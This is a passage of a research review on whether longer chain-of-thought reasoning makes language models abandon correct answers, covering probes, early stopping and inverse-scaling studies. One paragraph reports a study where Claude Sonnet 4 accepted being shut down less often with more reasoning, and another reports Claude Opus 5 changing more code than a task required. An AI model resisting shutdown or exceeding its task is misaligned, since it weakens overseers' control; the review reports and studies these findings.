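On arithmetic, Llama still wrote out intermediate steps after the rotation. It used 39 tokens per GSM8K question and got 86% right, about the same as with ordinary reasoning, which took 179 tokens. Much shorter working can therefore be enough here, but the answers still came from that working.

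Linear probes predicted which hidden states would lead to a correct answer on new questions without using the answers to those questions. Their average AUROC was 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen. They also worked to some extent on other tasks, with AUROCs of 0.66 and 0.63, respectively. The successful states therefore share some feature, but that feature may not be a solution to the question. Patched runs that gave no readable answer counted as failures, so a probe could do well partly by detecting states that lead the model to give any readable answer.

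### Error, solution or known answer

There is some evidence that models register their errors, but it is weak because the hidden states of a finished trace add only a little to the information in its text. Even a perfect error signal would not identify the correct answer. The patching experiments give stronger evidence that a model can often solve a problem it has just failed, if it can reason before answering. If the model had known the answer and discarded it, it should be able to give that answer without further reasoning, but patched runs that answered immediately were rarely correct.

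Hidden states can also contain a correct intermediate result when the model has no correct answer for its reasoning to overwrite. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-2-9B a task with nested brackets. They used probes to read the nesting depth from the model's hidden states with 82% accuracy, but the model got none of the answers right.

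None of the four studies shows a model discarding an answer it could have given. The most promising traces to check for this are the derailed ones that still had a high chance of success shortly before the failing step. Forcing the model to answer repeatedly at that point would show whether it already had the answer or was still working towards it.

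## Whether stopping at the early readable answer would do better

If further reasoning often displaced correct answers that a model already had, the model would do better to stop and give the early answer. Researchers can test this by interrupting a trace, taking the answer available at that point, and comparing its accuracy with that of the full trace. As before, F is the probability that a forced answer at that point is correct, and C is the probability that a continuation ends correctly. Then:

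accuracy gained by stopping = average of (F − C) over the stopping points

Stopping at the early readable answer raises accuracy if the later reasoning mostly changes correct answers to wrong ones. If the later reasoning only repeats the answer, accuracy stays the same and the model uses fewer tokens. If the model is still working out the answer when it is stopped, accuracy falls.

### When an answer becomes readable

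Testing this requires an early answer, and on some tasks there isn't one. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) used arithmetic problems such as A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?. They trained a separate linear probe for each token position, layer and variable, with no sum appearing in both the training and the test problems. Before Qwen2.5-7B had written anything, the best probes were 100% accurate for values stated in the problem, 36% to 51% accurate for values that took one step to compute, such as B here, and only 17% to 23% accurate for values that took two or three steps.

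Eight other models gave similar results on the two-step problem. Five of the nine had the same score for the final answer, 17.8%, which is probably just the share of the most common digit. Every value the models needed became readable while they wrote their working, typically a few tokens before it appeared in the text. On problems like these, a model that stopped before the relevant step would have little information from which to answer.

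Kudo and colleagues also patched hidden states from one problem into another. Patching the states of the written working often changed the final answer, whereas patching those of the problem statement had little effect. But they held the working fixed, so the model could read "A = 1 + 5" and only had to add two numbers. The result shows that models use their working when they have it, but not that they had no answer before writing it.

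Some of the errors in this study look more like overwriting. When Llama-3.2-3B wrote a wrong value for B, the probe had often decoded the correct value at an earlier token. But the models solved nearly all of these problems, so there were few errors to examine, and B is only an intermediate result.

Answers that depend on recall or judgement are readable much earlier. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* tested five small non-reasoning models on yes-or-no questions, using a linear probe on the last token before the reasoning to predict each model's own final answer. On questions about anachronisms, social norms and sports, the probe's AUROC was above 0.9 in 14 of 15 model-task combinations. On logical deduction, where reasoning helped more, it was between 0.69 and 0.88.

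The researchers then steered the models by adding the probe's direction to the hidden states at every token the models generated. This often flipped answers that had been correct. Random directions of the same size flipped up to about half of the answers, as expected if a model is guessing between two options, so only flips beyond that rate are clearly due to the probe's direction. The difference between the probe's direction and random ones was largest in the two biggest models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-7B.

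After a flip, the models sometimes invented a premise to fit the new answer. In one trace, the model called the footballer Lionel Messi a basketball player. In other traces, the premises were true but the conclusion didn't follow from them. The steering also acted on the answer tokens, so some flips may have bypassed the reasoning. Steering rarely worked on the one reasoning model the researchers tested.

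These experiments include the simplest early-exit test, which is to stop before any reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy in 13 of the 20 combinations of model and task and lowered it in six. Five of the six drops were 1.4 points or less, which is within the noise for 500 questions. The exception was Qwen2.5-1.5B on anachronisms, where accuracy fell from 77.6% to 67.2% with reasoning.

Bad reasoning also did the most damage on Anachronisms. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most a fifth of each model's correct answers, so the models hardly needed the reasoning. But when the researchers altered it to support the wrong answer, every model switched its answer more than half the time. An early correct answer can be easy to overturn, although this doesn't show how often models write such misleading reasoning themselves.

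### Early exit in large reasoning models

Boppana and colleagues ran the test on two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. At each step of a trace they compared an attention probe, a forced answer and a monitor. The monitor was a second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the text so far and named the option the first model seemed likely to choose, or named none.

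The monitor lagged well behind the other two on MMLU-Redux, where most questions require recall. On GPQA Diamond, which requires more steps, all three started low and improved together. The researchers measured this by comparing the slopes of the probe's and the monitor's accuracy, where a difference of zero means that both rose at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. For gpt-oss, the figures were 0.435 and 0.227, so performative reasoning seems to have remained fairly common in that model even on hard questions.

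The single-token linear probes were near chance, so this comparison depended on the attention probes. The researchers trained these on MMLU-Redux and applied them unchanged to GPQA Diamond, which may have made answers there look less readable than they were. But forced answers, which require no probe training, followed the same pattern.

Early probe accuracy also depended on model size. On the same MMLU-Redux questions, the probe for a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 started near chance, while the probe for the full model was accurate almost immediately. Newer models solve more problems without written reasoning, so they have more correct early answers that reasoning could overwrite.

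If models were throwing away settled answers, one might expect reversals in traces where the probe was confident throughout. The monitor marked a reversal at every step where a model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. In 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux traces from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never dropped below that. About one step in 50 was a reversal in those traces, compared with one in 22 in the rest. For gpt-oss, the rates were one in 19 in the confident traces and one in 10 in the rest. Reversals were therefore about half as frequent in confident traces, which is a weaker pattern than the claim in the paper's abstract that such steps occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in the probe's output.

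The reversals also did not line up reliably with changes in the probe's output. DeepSeek-R1's reconsiderations tended to follow such changes on MMLU-Redux but not on GPQA Diamond, and in gpt-oss the order seemed to be reversed. The results also changed with the size of the time window. A written "wait" is therefore a poor guide to when a model should stop.

For the exit test itself, the researchers stopped each trace when the probe's confidence reached a threshold and took the probe's prediction as the answer. Boppana and colleagues give these results for a threshold of 95%:

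| Model | Questions | Accuracy, as a share of the full trace's | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU-Redux | 96.7% | 67.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA Diamond | 100.8% | 33.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | MMLU-Redux | 94.9% | 61.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | GPQA Diamond | 98.2% | 26.1% |

Three of the four results are small losses. The fourth, 100.8%, is a gain of one correct answer, since the test set had 157 questions. With a threshold of 80%, DeepSeek-R1 saved 50% of its tokens on GPQA Diamond but kept only 97% of its accuracy, so the reasoning between the 80% and 95% thresholds was probably still improving some answers. The paper also reports that the probe for gpt-oss was more accurate than the model's final answers on GPQA Diamond. The table doesn't show this advantage at 95%, so it must depend on the threshold.

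In one of the paper's examples, DeepSeek-R1 was asked what a line of code would print in Python 3, and the probe reached 90% confidence in an answer based on Python 2. At step 38, the model identified the difference between the versions and corrected its answer. A rule that stopped at 90% confidence would have returned the Python 2 answer.

This test is poorly suited to detecting overwriting because the probe predicts the model's own final answer. If the model is about to replace a right answer with a wrong one, a good probe will tend to predict the wrong one. A high threshold makes this worse because it selects the points where the final answer is most predictable and stopping is least likely to change it.

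On 102 exam questions that Qwen3-8B answered incorrectly, Han and colleagues' final-answer probe gave the model's wrong answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5%. Stopping early and using the probe's answer would mostly have repeated the model's mistakes.

### Stopping when the answer settles or looks correct

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, made the model answer after every sentence of its reasoning and looked for the sentence that raised its confidence most. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so answers tended to settle abruptly. They settled after 13% to 23% of the reasoning trace in Gemma 4 26B and after 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b. On MATH-500, stopping once a probe detected that the answer had settled saved 35% to 55% of the trace, depending on the model, and the researchers report a negligible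 loss of accuracy.

The researchers also changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition problems. When they changed a fifth of the numbers after the answer had settled, the model kept its answer in 95% of runs, compared with 61% when the changed numbers came before. The comparison is uneven because the model could still read its intact earlier working in the first case, while in the second the researchers had removed everything that followed.

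Scalena and colleagues dropped every trace in which the model was already correct without reasoning, and they required the reasoning to raise confidence in the correct answer by at least 0.5. Those choices suit a study of how reasoning builds an answer, but they exclude the cases in which reasoning could have lost a correct direct answer. The remaining traces do show a danger of stopping too soon, because gpt-oss-20b often passed through temporary answers, to which it gave an average probability of 0.69, before settling.

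A probe for correctness is better for this test. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, cut reasoning traces at words such as "wait" and had another language model extract and grade the intermediate answer in each piece. They trained small probes to predict the grade from the hidden state at the end of the piece. On new answers to the same kind of mathematics problem, the probes' AUROC was above 0.7 for every model, and above 0.9 for a 32-billion-parameter model on competition problems. Probes for logic puzzles did worse, with an AUROC of 0.67 for an 8-billion-parameter model.

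Zhang and colleagues stopped the model's reasoning once the probe's score was high enough, which cut the number of tokens by up to 24% without lowering accuracy. If models often lost correct intermediate answers, this rule should also have raised accuracy, because it is meant to stop the model before it abandons a correct answer. One possible reason accuracy didn't rise is that the probe's score is high enough mostly on easy problems, where the model succeeds whether or not it stops early. The probes also worked poorly outside the subject they were trained on. One trained on school mathematics had an AUROC of only 0.56 on logic puzzles.

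Success probes instead predict the outcome of the whole trace. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, obtained an AUROC of 0.84 on mathematics problems using only the first four reasoning tokens. Part of that score came from separating easy problems from hard ones, since it fell to 0.77 among easy problems and 0.72 among hard ones. David also capped the output at 512 tokens, so a probe could score well by detecting problems that the model had no room to finish.

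Even a perfect forecast of success is not enough to decide when to stop, because it estimates only C, the chance that the trace will end correctly. The decision also depends on F, the chance that the current answer is correct. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* illustrates this with two traces that both have a C of 50%. F is 75% in one and 25% in the other, so stopping raises the chance of a correct answer by 25 percentage points in the first and lowers it by 25 in the second.

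Knowing F alone is no better. In the experiment with inserted false corrections, described earlier, most forced answers were wrong immediately after the insertion. When the model continued reasoning, its final answer was correct 93.6% of the time, almost the same as the 94.4% without the insertion. A rule that stopped when the current answer changed would have stopped right after the insertion and usually returned a wrong answer.

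### How much a perfect stopping rule could gain

The same study measured how much stopping early could improve accuracy at most. The researchers forced an answer every 512 tokens in mathematics traces from two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, then used the correct answers to choose the best checkpoint to stop at in each trace. This raised accuracy from 77.3% to 79.1% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 77.5% to 80.0% for the 7-billion-parameter one. With 110 and 80 test traces respectively, each gain amounts to two more correct answers.

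Even this small gain is overstated in one respect, because a rule that uses the correct answers to decide when to stop also benefits from lucky guesses. The rule could miss correct answers that appeared only briefly between checkpoints, but those would be weak evidence that the model knew the answer.

The researchers replayed 44 practical stopping rules on the smaller model and 21 on the larger, including fixed cut-offs and rules that stop when successive answers agree. None raised accuracy while using fewer tokens. On the smaller model, the rules that saved tokens lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 45.5 points. The small gain from halting Gemma 4 12B, described earlier, applied only to questions with known losses.

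Plots of accuracy against length can make early stopping look much more promising than this. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy among unfinished traces fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. That drop could occur even if stopping at 2,048 tokens would not help, because traces leave the average as they finish. If three of four unfinished traces have the correct answer and two of those three finish, accuracy among the remaining traces falls from 75% to 50%, even though no answer has changed.

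*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* separates the two effects by comparing the same traces at successive lengths:

change in accuracy = change in the answers of traces still running + change in which traces are still running

For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the decline of 8.3 combines a gain of 8.5 from traces that kept going and a loss of 16.8 from the departure of traces that had finished, most of them correct. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the gain was 20.0 and the loss 24.4, for a decline of 4.4. Stopping these models at 2,048 tokens would have given up those gains. The estimated change among traces that kept going was positive in all 11 configurations the researchers tried, although at the longest limit, 16,384 tokens, the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no change.

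### The few questions that lose a lot

An average near zero can hide a few questions on which the model should have stopped, because gains on other questions offset the losses.

The losses are concentrated in a few problems. The researchers sampled four new continuations from each of the 379 points where the 1.5-billion-parameter model's forced answer was correct. Accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on average, but all four continuations kept the correct answer at 348 of those points. At 13 others, at least two of the four lost it.

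Twelve of the 379 points came from traces that had originally ended wrong. New continuations from those 12 were correct only 47.9% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the other points. In a separate set of eight traces for each of 367 problems, some traces had a correct answer early but ended with a wrong one. The ten problems where this happened most often accounted for 40% of these cases. In five problems it happened in at least five of the eight traces, whereas no problems would be expected to reach that level if the rate were equal across problems.

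A drop of about 50 points on a few problems is far too large to be explained by a few unlucky draws, and these 12 points are better candidates for overwriting than the averages. But the researchers generated each forced answer by always choosing the most probable token, so F equals 1 whenever that answer is correct, even if the model only slightly preferred it to a wrong one. If the two answers were almost tied, the continuations should split evenly between them, and the drop would not mean that the model had lost an answer it knew.

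## Tasks and conditions in which longer reasoning lowers accuracy

If a few questions account for most lost answers, those questions may share a feature. Premise 4 of the overwriting claim requires a shared feature that predicts losses on new questions. Several research groups have looked for kinds of task on which accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer, a pattern they call inverse scaling. The strength of such evidence depends on how the researchers varied the length, because long traces and wrong answers tend to occur together even where reasoning does no harm.

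### Harder questions draw longer traces

Models write more on questions they find hard, so their long traces will tend to be less accurate than their short ones, even if reasoning helps on every question. For example, reasoning might take 500 tokens on a test's easy questions and raise accuracy from 80% to 95%, and take 4,000 tokens on the hard ones and raise accuracy from 10% to 40%. A plot of accuracy against length would then fall from 95% to 40%, although reasoning helped on both kinds of question.

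*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) partly controls for task difficulty by dividing tasks at the median difficulty and traces at each model's median length. On the easier tasks, Qwen3-32B was right 75% of the time with short traces and 63% with long ones. On the harder tasks, it was right 22% of the time with short traces and 45% with long ones. Qwen3-235B, which the study classes as a non-reasoning model, did better with short outputs on both halves. Difficulty still varies within each half, though, and the longest traces in each half probably come from its hardest tasks. That could explain why short traces look better, but not why Qwen3-32B did better with long traces on the harder tasks.

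Comparing several responses to the same question controls for difficulty but does not show whether the length caused the errors. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) cites work in which models lengthened their solutions mainly by revising them, and the number of "Wait" tokens rose in proportion to the length. The models could have introduced errors while revising, or revised because they had already made errors.

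An experimenter can avoid both problems by controlling the reasoning length with an effort setting, a budget in the prompt, or truncation of the trace. The cleanest method is to compare F and C from a single checkpoint, since the question and the text so far are the same. But asking for longer reasoning may suggest that the question is hard, and a longer run is more likely to reach a token or time limit, in which case a missing answer counts as wrong.

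### Irrelevant material and misleading features

Gema and colleagues built tasks to look for inverse scaling and ran them on nine reasoning models from 2025. They used both methods described at the start: prompts that set a budget, and natural variation among five responses to the same question. They counted a trend as inverse only if accuracy fell by more than 2% and the confidence intervals did not overlap.

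The study's simplest task is counting. The prompt mentions two things, such as an apple and an orange, and ends by asking how many fruits there are, so the answer is always 2. In between, the researchers inserted one to five distractors, either statements containing numbers, such as probabilities, or snippets of Python code. With little or no reasoning, all the models got nearly every question with numerical distractors right. As the reasoning budget rose, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on these questions dropped from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%. With code distractors, it dropped to about 80%.

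This is good evidence that the longer reasoning did harm, because the researchers set the reasoning budget and kept the question the same. When nearly all direct answers are correct, longer reasoning can correct very few, so the net fall in accuracy is about equal to the share of questions that went from right to wrong.

The largest drop reported by Gema and colleagues is weaker evidence that longer reasoning lowers accuracy. With five numerical distractors, DeepSeek-R1 was right in about 70% of its shortest responses and only 30% of its longest, but its accuracy stayed flat when the prompt set the reasoning budget. Its long responses may therefore have been long because they had already gone wrong. When the researchers raised the effort setting of OpenAI's o3, its accuracy held steady on the numerical distractors and rose on the ones with code. o3 also wrote shorter traces than the other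 two models on the numerical version, which Gema and colleagues say may partly explain its stability.

In a variant, the researchers phrased trivial questions like famous paradoxes. In one, a room of n people has a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, and the model must say how many rooms there are. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 became less accurate on these questions as their reasoning budgets rose. When the researchers set the budget in the prompt, adding more distractors tended to improve accuracy, most of all for o3. They suggest that the extra material made the paradox harder to recognise, so the models were less likely to apply its complicated solution.

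The models kept their high accuracy on four standard arithmetic benchmarks as reasoning got longer, including GSM-IC, which adds irrelevant sentences to school mathematics problems. Irrelevant material alone is therefore not enough to make longer reasoning lower accuracy. The effect may depend on a question so simple that the distractors look like the real task.

Gema and colleagues also had the models predict students' grades, on a scale from 0 to 10, from details such as hours of study, sleep and stress. As the reasoning budget rose, the predictions of Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini became less accurate, but those of Qwen3-32B improved. Study hours correlated most strongly with the real grades (0.73), but with longer reasoning Claude Opus 4 relied on them less and gave more weight to sleep and stress. When the prompt included 8 or 16 students with their grades, reasoning length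 made no clear difference for eight of the nine models. The models could not have known any student's grade, so the drop in accuracy came from replacing a good rule of thumb with a worse one, not from losing a known answer.

The last task consisted of 200 logic puzzles in which the solver combines clues to fill in a grid. When length varied naturally, longer responses were less accurate in all nine models. When the prompt set the budget, results were mixed. Claude Opus 4 improved overall, though not steadily, and the changes in five other models were too noisy to classify. Gema and colleagues conclude that models overthink more when they choose the length themselves. A simpler explanation is that models write longer responses when they are stuck. In the longest responses, models tried one hypothesis after another, particularly when they reached a contradiction, which fits both explanations.

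The study also included questions without a right answer. When asked about being replaced by a better assistant, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being turned off in 60% of responses with little reasoning and 47% with a large reasoning budget, while the rate for o3 rose slightly. These shifts are changes in what the models express rather than losses of accuracy.

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of these tasks on 2026 models, so it isn't known whether the counting result holds for current systems.

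### Easy questions

Models usually answer easy questions correctly without reasoning, which leaves little room for improvement. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested open models on simple operations with letters, such as counting the characters in a word. The clearest loss was in recognising palindromes. After four worked examples, Qwen3.6-27B judged 95.2% of 800 strings correctly without thinking and 88.6% with it, a net loss of about 53 correct answers, which is too many to attribute to chance. But the researchers singled out this result from six tasks, and Gemma 4 31B did about equally well with and without thinking on the tasks it had nearly mastered.

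DeepSeek-R1-32B did better with thinking on several tasks, but it also reasoned in its "non-thinking" setting, which only stopped the software from accounting for the trace separately. This apparently opposite result therefore doesn't compare reasoning with no reasoning.

*Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* compares 53 models on basic arithmetic. The reasoning models wrote 18 times as many tokens as the others and were sometimes less accurate, but other differences between the models may explain the lower accuracy. When GPT-5 and the o-series models were each tested at low and high reasoning effort, the extra reasoning neither raised nor lowered their accuracy.

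A benchmark designed to catch overthinking on easy questions provides the strongest contrary evidence. Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *OptimalThinkingBench*, had Llama-4-Maverick write questions on 72 subjects, such as the length in centimetres of a one-metre rod. They kept a question only if the same model then answered it correctly eight times out of eight, and added 133 easy mathematics problems. Their main results cover four models in both modes:

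| Model | Accuracy without thinking | Accuracy with thinking | Average thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 89.0% | 93.8% | 1,519 |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.9% | 98.1% | 1,588 |
| Qwen3-235B | 96.9% | 98.3% | 1,632 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.4% | 99.3% | 706 |

All four models were more accurate with thinking, and Claude Sonnet 4 made about a quarter as many errors. The paper's abstract says that thinking models often spend hundreds of tokens on the simplest queries "without improving performance", but the benchmark's main score for easy questions combines accuracy with length. A correct answer earns one point minus a thousandth of a point for every thinking token, and nothing after 1,000 tokens. Thinking lowers Qwen3-8B's score from 95.8 to 16.3, although the model gets more questions right. The benchmark shows that thinking on easy questions uses many tokens, but provides very little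 evidence that it makes models lose correct answers.

### Social inference

Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, tested nine models on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. Reasoning effort had the largest effect on HiToM, a set of stories with questions such as where Anna thinks Ben thinks the apple is, nested up to four levels deep. When o3's effort was raised from lowest to highest, its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 69.3%. Effort made hardly any difference on ToMATO and ToMBench, two benchmarks with less deeply nested questions.

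The researchers set the reasoning effort, so difficulty can't explain the drop in accuracy, but a limit on output might. Wherever they could adjust the limit, they allowed each model at most 2,048 tokens, or roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English. DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM clustered at that length, as they would if the software had cut off many responses before the answer.

A second experiment fits the same explanation. Gong and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning after 1,500 tokens and made it answer, which raised its accuracy on HiToM from 48.1% to 70.6%. It had scored 55.8% without reasoning, so 1,500 tokens of reasoning worked better than none. If the model had been reaching its token limit before it could answer, stopping its reasoning early would have raised accuracy by letting it answer. The gain would then not be evidence that longer reasoning overwrites correct answers.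 The drop for o3 could have the same cause if its hidden reasoning counted towards the limit.

Some reasoning did help on HiToM. When Gong and colleagues asked non-reasoning models to work step by step, the accuracy of DeepSeek-V3 rose from 66.5% to 72.3% and that of Qwen3-32B from 52.5% to 64.7%. On the other two benchmarks, the non-reasoning model scored higher than the reasoning model in every pairing on ToMATO, which uses conversations, but lower in every pairing on ToMBench, which covers a wider range of mental states.

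Qwen3-32B answered 97 of the most deeply nested questions correctly without reasoning and 107 with it, but only 58 were correct both ways. With reasoning, the model therefore gained 49 correct answers and lost 39, a loss that can't be seen from the totals alone. Those 39 may include unlucky guesses and responses that the limit cut off, but they would be a good place to look for overwriting.

Social questions also have less certain answers than counting or arithmetic. Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues (2026), in *PERSO*, wrote questions about what participants in Reddit arguments believed, felt and intended. Three annotators could read what the person wrote next, yet any two of them chose the same emotion only 70% to 75% of the time. When a model changes its answer to such a question, the official answer is a poor guide to whether the model has abandoned a correct one.

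### Common-sense traps

The 100 questions in *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) each have an obvious answer that is wrong. One is whether to walk or drive to a car rental agency across the street to return a car. Thinking raised the overall accuracy of GPT-5.4 from 70.7% to 74.0% and that of Claude Opus 4.6 from 77.3% to 80.3%, but it lowered accuracy in some of the 20 categories. GPT-5.4 lost 26.7 percentage points on everyday physics and 13.3 on negation, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 20 on questions that depend on the scope of a word.

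Tang suggests that the models' first intuition was sometimes right and that further deliberation led them away from it. The samples are too small to support this. Each of the 20 categories has five questions. The paper mentions ten runs per question, but it also gives a total of 300 responses per model, which means three runs, and the reported percentages fit that total. The 26.7-point drop is then four responses out of 15. Chance alone would produce some drops of that kind across 20 categories, and the two models lost accuracy in different categories. Both models gained most in the same category, questions about what someone really means, where accuracy rose by 26.7 and 33.3 points.

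### Factual recall

Some reasoning is often better than none for recalling facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* and *Thinking to Recall* both found that reasoning helped models retrieve facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly. Results on *OptimalThinkingBench*, much of which consists of simple general-knowledge questions, also suggest that some reasoning helps.

Adding more reasoning seems to do much less. In an evaluation of 12 reasoning models on two knowledge-intensive benchmarks, longer thinking did not consistently improve accuracy, except in Gemini 2.5 Flash. It also did not consistently reduce hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact. These findings are compatible if a model usually finds a fact early in its reasoning or not at all.

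Models can also invent facts while reasoning, and *Thinking to Recall* linked these inventions to wrong final answers. But a model that doesn't know a fact is likely both to make something up in its reasoning and to answer incorrectly. To show that the invention caused the error, researchers need to compare reasoning traces for the same question.

The TruthfulQA result described earlier is the best evidence that longer reasoning lowers accuracy on factual questions, because it compares answers within the same trace. The result may not apply to ordinary facts, since the benchmark targets common falsehoods.

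### Frontier models at maximum effort

Users of commercial models can choose an effort level, and developers publish scores at several levels. These scores cover much newer models than most of the academic studies, and the highest setting sometimes doesn't score best. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 reached its best score on SWE-bench Pro, a test of real software engineering problems, at the second-highest setting, with maximum effort "performing comparably". According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Fable 5 did best at high rather than maximum effort on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business. On DeepSearchQA, a web research test, Mythos 5 scored lower at high effort than at medium.

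Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model scored highest on FrontierCode, a set of 150 programming tasks, at medium effort (53.4%), and that its scores declined above high effort. Anthropic found that the model was making more changes to the code than the task required, which the benchmark penalizes. A brief instruction to stay within the task restored performance on most of the affected tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance* reports that the benchmark's developer also considers this behaviour expected. A program that fixes the problem and tidies the surrounding code may still be correct, so a lower score here doesn't mean that the model lost the solution.

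On FrontierBench, a set of 74 difficult technical tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 44.4% at the second-highest effort setting and 43% at the maximum, a difference that Anthropic attributes to noise. More effort generally helped, with scores rising from 25% at low effort to 39% at high.

A test's setup can also lower the scores of long runs. In earlier tests on DRACO, a benchmark for research reports, Claude models had to mark their final report with tags. At high effort they occasionally left the tags out, so the grading software scored complete reports as empty. This stopped when Anthropic had the models write the report to a file instead. On a mathematical olympiad, Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.8 at high effort because runs at higher settings sometimes exceeded the token limit.

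Outside testers at FutureSearch also found small declines on more than 150 web research tasks, reported in *Higher effort settings in LLMs can reduce accuracy*. GPT-5 scored 49.6% at low effort, 48.6% at medium and 48.1% at high. With higher effort, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 49.9% to 47.9%, while Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 53.1% to 55.0%. FutureSearch gives no margins of error. It calls GPT-5's decline a 3-point penalty, but the decline is 1.5 points, or about two tasks.

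These results are a good reason not to assume that maximum effort is best, but they are weak evidence of overwriting because a higher effort setting also changes how many searches, edits and other actions a model takes.

### Where researchers also measured hidden states

None of the studies of reasoning length introduced in this section measured hidden states, so the direct answer is only a proxy for latent knowledge. The model may never have represented that answer during the run in which it reasoned. The proxy is most reliable for the counting questions, where direct answers were almost always right. It is much less reliable on HiToM, where many direct answers were wrong and some of the correct ones were probably guesses.

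The studies that found the accuracy drops on anachronisms and film recommendations, described earlier, did examine hidden states. But neither the probes in the first study nor the patching in the second shows that the correct answer was present in a particular trace before the model went wrong.

| Condition | Loss with reasoning or with more of it | Strongest contrary result | Hidden states measured? |
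|---|---|---|---|
| Counting with distractors | Claude Opus 4: from near 100% to 80–90% | No loss on arithmetic with irrelevant sentences | No |
| Misleading features in grade prediction | Three models became less accurate | Examples removed the effect in eight of nine models | No |
| Logic puzzles | Longer responses less accurate in all nine models | Claude Opus 4 improved overall with larger budgets | No |
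| Easy questions | Qwen3.6-27B on palindromes: 95.2% to 88.6% | Claude Sonnet 4 on easy questions: 97.4% to 99.3% | No |
| Social inference | o3 on HiToM: 83.8% to 69.3%, possibly because of the output limit | Reasoning models ahead in every pairing on ToMBench | No |
| Common-sense traps | GPT-5.4 in one category: 4 of 15 responses | Overall gain of about 3 points in both models | No |
| Factual recall | gpt-oss-20b on TruthfulQA: 3.56% excess reversals | Reasoning recovered facts that models couldn't recall directly | Only in separate work on direct answers |
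| Maximum effort in coding | Claude Opus 5 best at medium effort on FrontierCode | A brief instruction restored most of the score | No |
| Anachronisms | Qwen2.5-1.5B: 77.6% to 67.2% | No other model or task in the study lost more than 1.4 points | Yes, for the model's own final answer |
| Film recommendations | Llama-3.1-8B: 63% to 53% | Average over 25 tasks rose from 46% to 69% | Yes, through patching and probes for successful patches |

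## How written steps can turn a correct answer into a wrong one

Studies of reasoning length usually measure how far accuracy drops, not how the errors arise. In some proposed mechanisms the model has the right answer and loses it, while in others it makes a mistake along the way and never has it. Both kinds can produce the same plot of accuracy against length.

### Errors that add up

The simplest explanation is that every written step can go wrong. If each step is right 98% of the time and a single error ruins the answer, a ten-step chain succeeds 82% of the time and a fifty-step chain 36%. Fewer steps aren't automatically better, though, because each one then has to cover more of the reasoning.

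Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, built a mathematical model of this trade-off. A task consists of T operations, such as the additions in a long sum, which the language model divides evenly over N steps. At each step it must write down the right sub-problem, which fails with probability σ, and then solve it, which fails with probability E. Leaving out a constant factor, accuracy is:

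A(N) = [(1 − σ)(1 − E)]^N

In the simplest version, E = T/(NM), where M is the model's capability, so each sub-problem gets easier as the number of steps, N, grows. For example, if T is 24, M is 30 and σ is 2%, accuracy is 20% with one step, 38% with five and 27% with 24. Doubling M reduces the best number of steps from five to two.

Wu and colleagues tested the idea on small GPT-2 models, which they trained to add up numbers with a set number of additions per step. On sums with 24 additions, one model was right 96% of the time with 5 steps, 89% with 12 and 68% with 24. The researchers set the number of steps, so harder questions can't explain the drop.

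They also found that the best solution length on hard competition problems fell from 14 steps for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 4 steps for the 72-billion-parameter version. The larger model was up to 40 percentage points more accurate at its best length than at its longest. This gap probably overstates the effect of length, because the researchers chose the best length after seeing the results, and some of the longest solutions may be long because the model was stuck.

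A rise and fall in accuracy as reasoning gets longer does not by itself show that errors are accumulating. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) objects that Wu and colleagues' model depends on specific assumptions about how errors grow with difficulty. It derives a best length from a different theory, which treats a task as a tree of smaller decisions. In this theory, reasoning lowers accuracy when the tree has too few branches at each decision.

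The formula also treats every error as final, whereas reasoning models can correct their mistakes. *Re²* (2026) tested how persistent early mistakes are by truncating incorrect responses and having the model continue them. For most of these responses, the model was much less accurate when it continued from the first 20% than when it started afresh, and keeping more of the response lowered accuracy further. Many traces therefore seem to go wrong early, probably before the model has worked out a correct answer that later steps could overwrite.

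### Losing track of the problem

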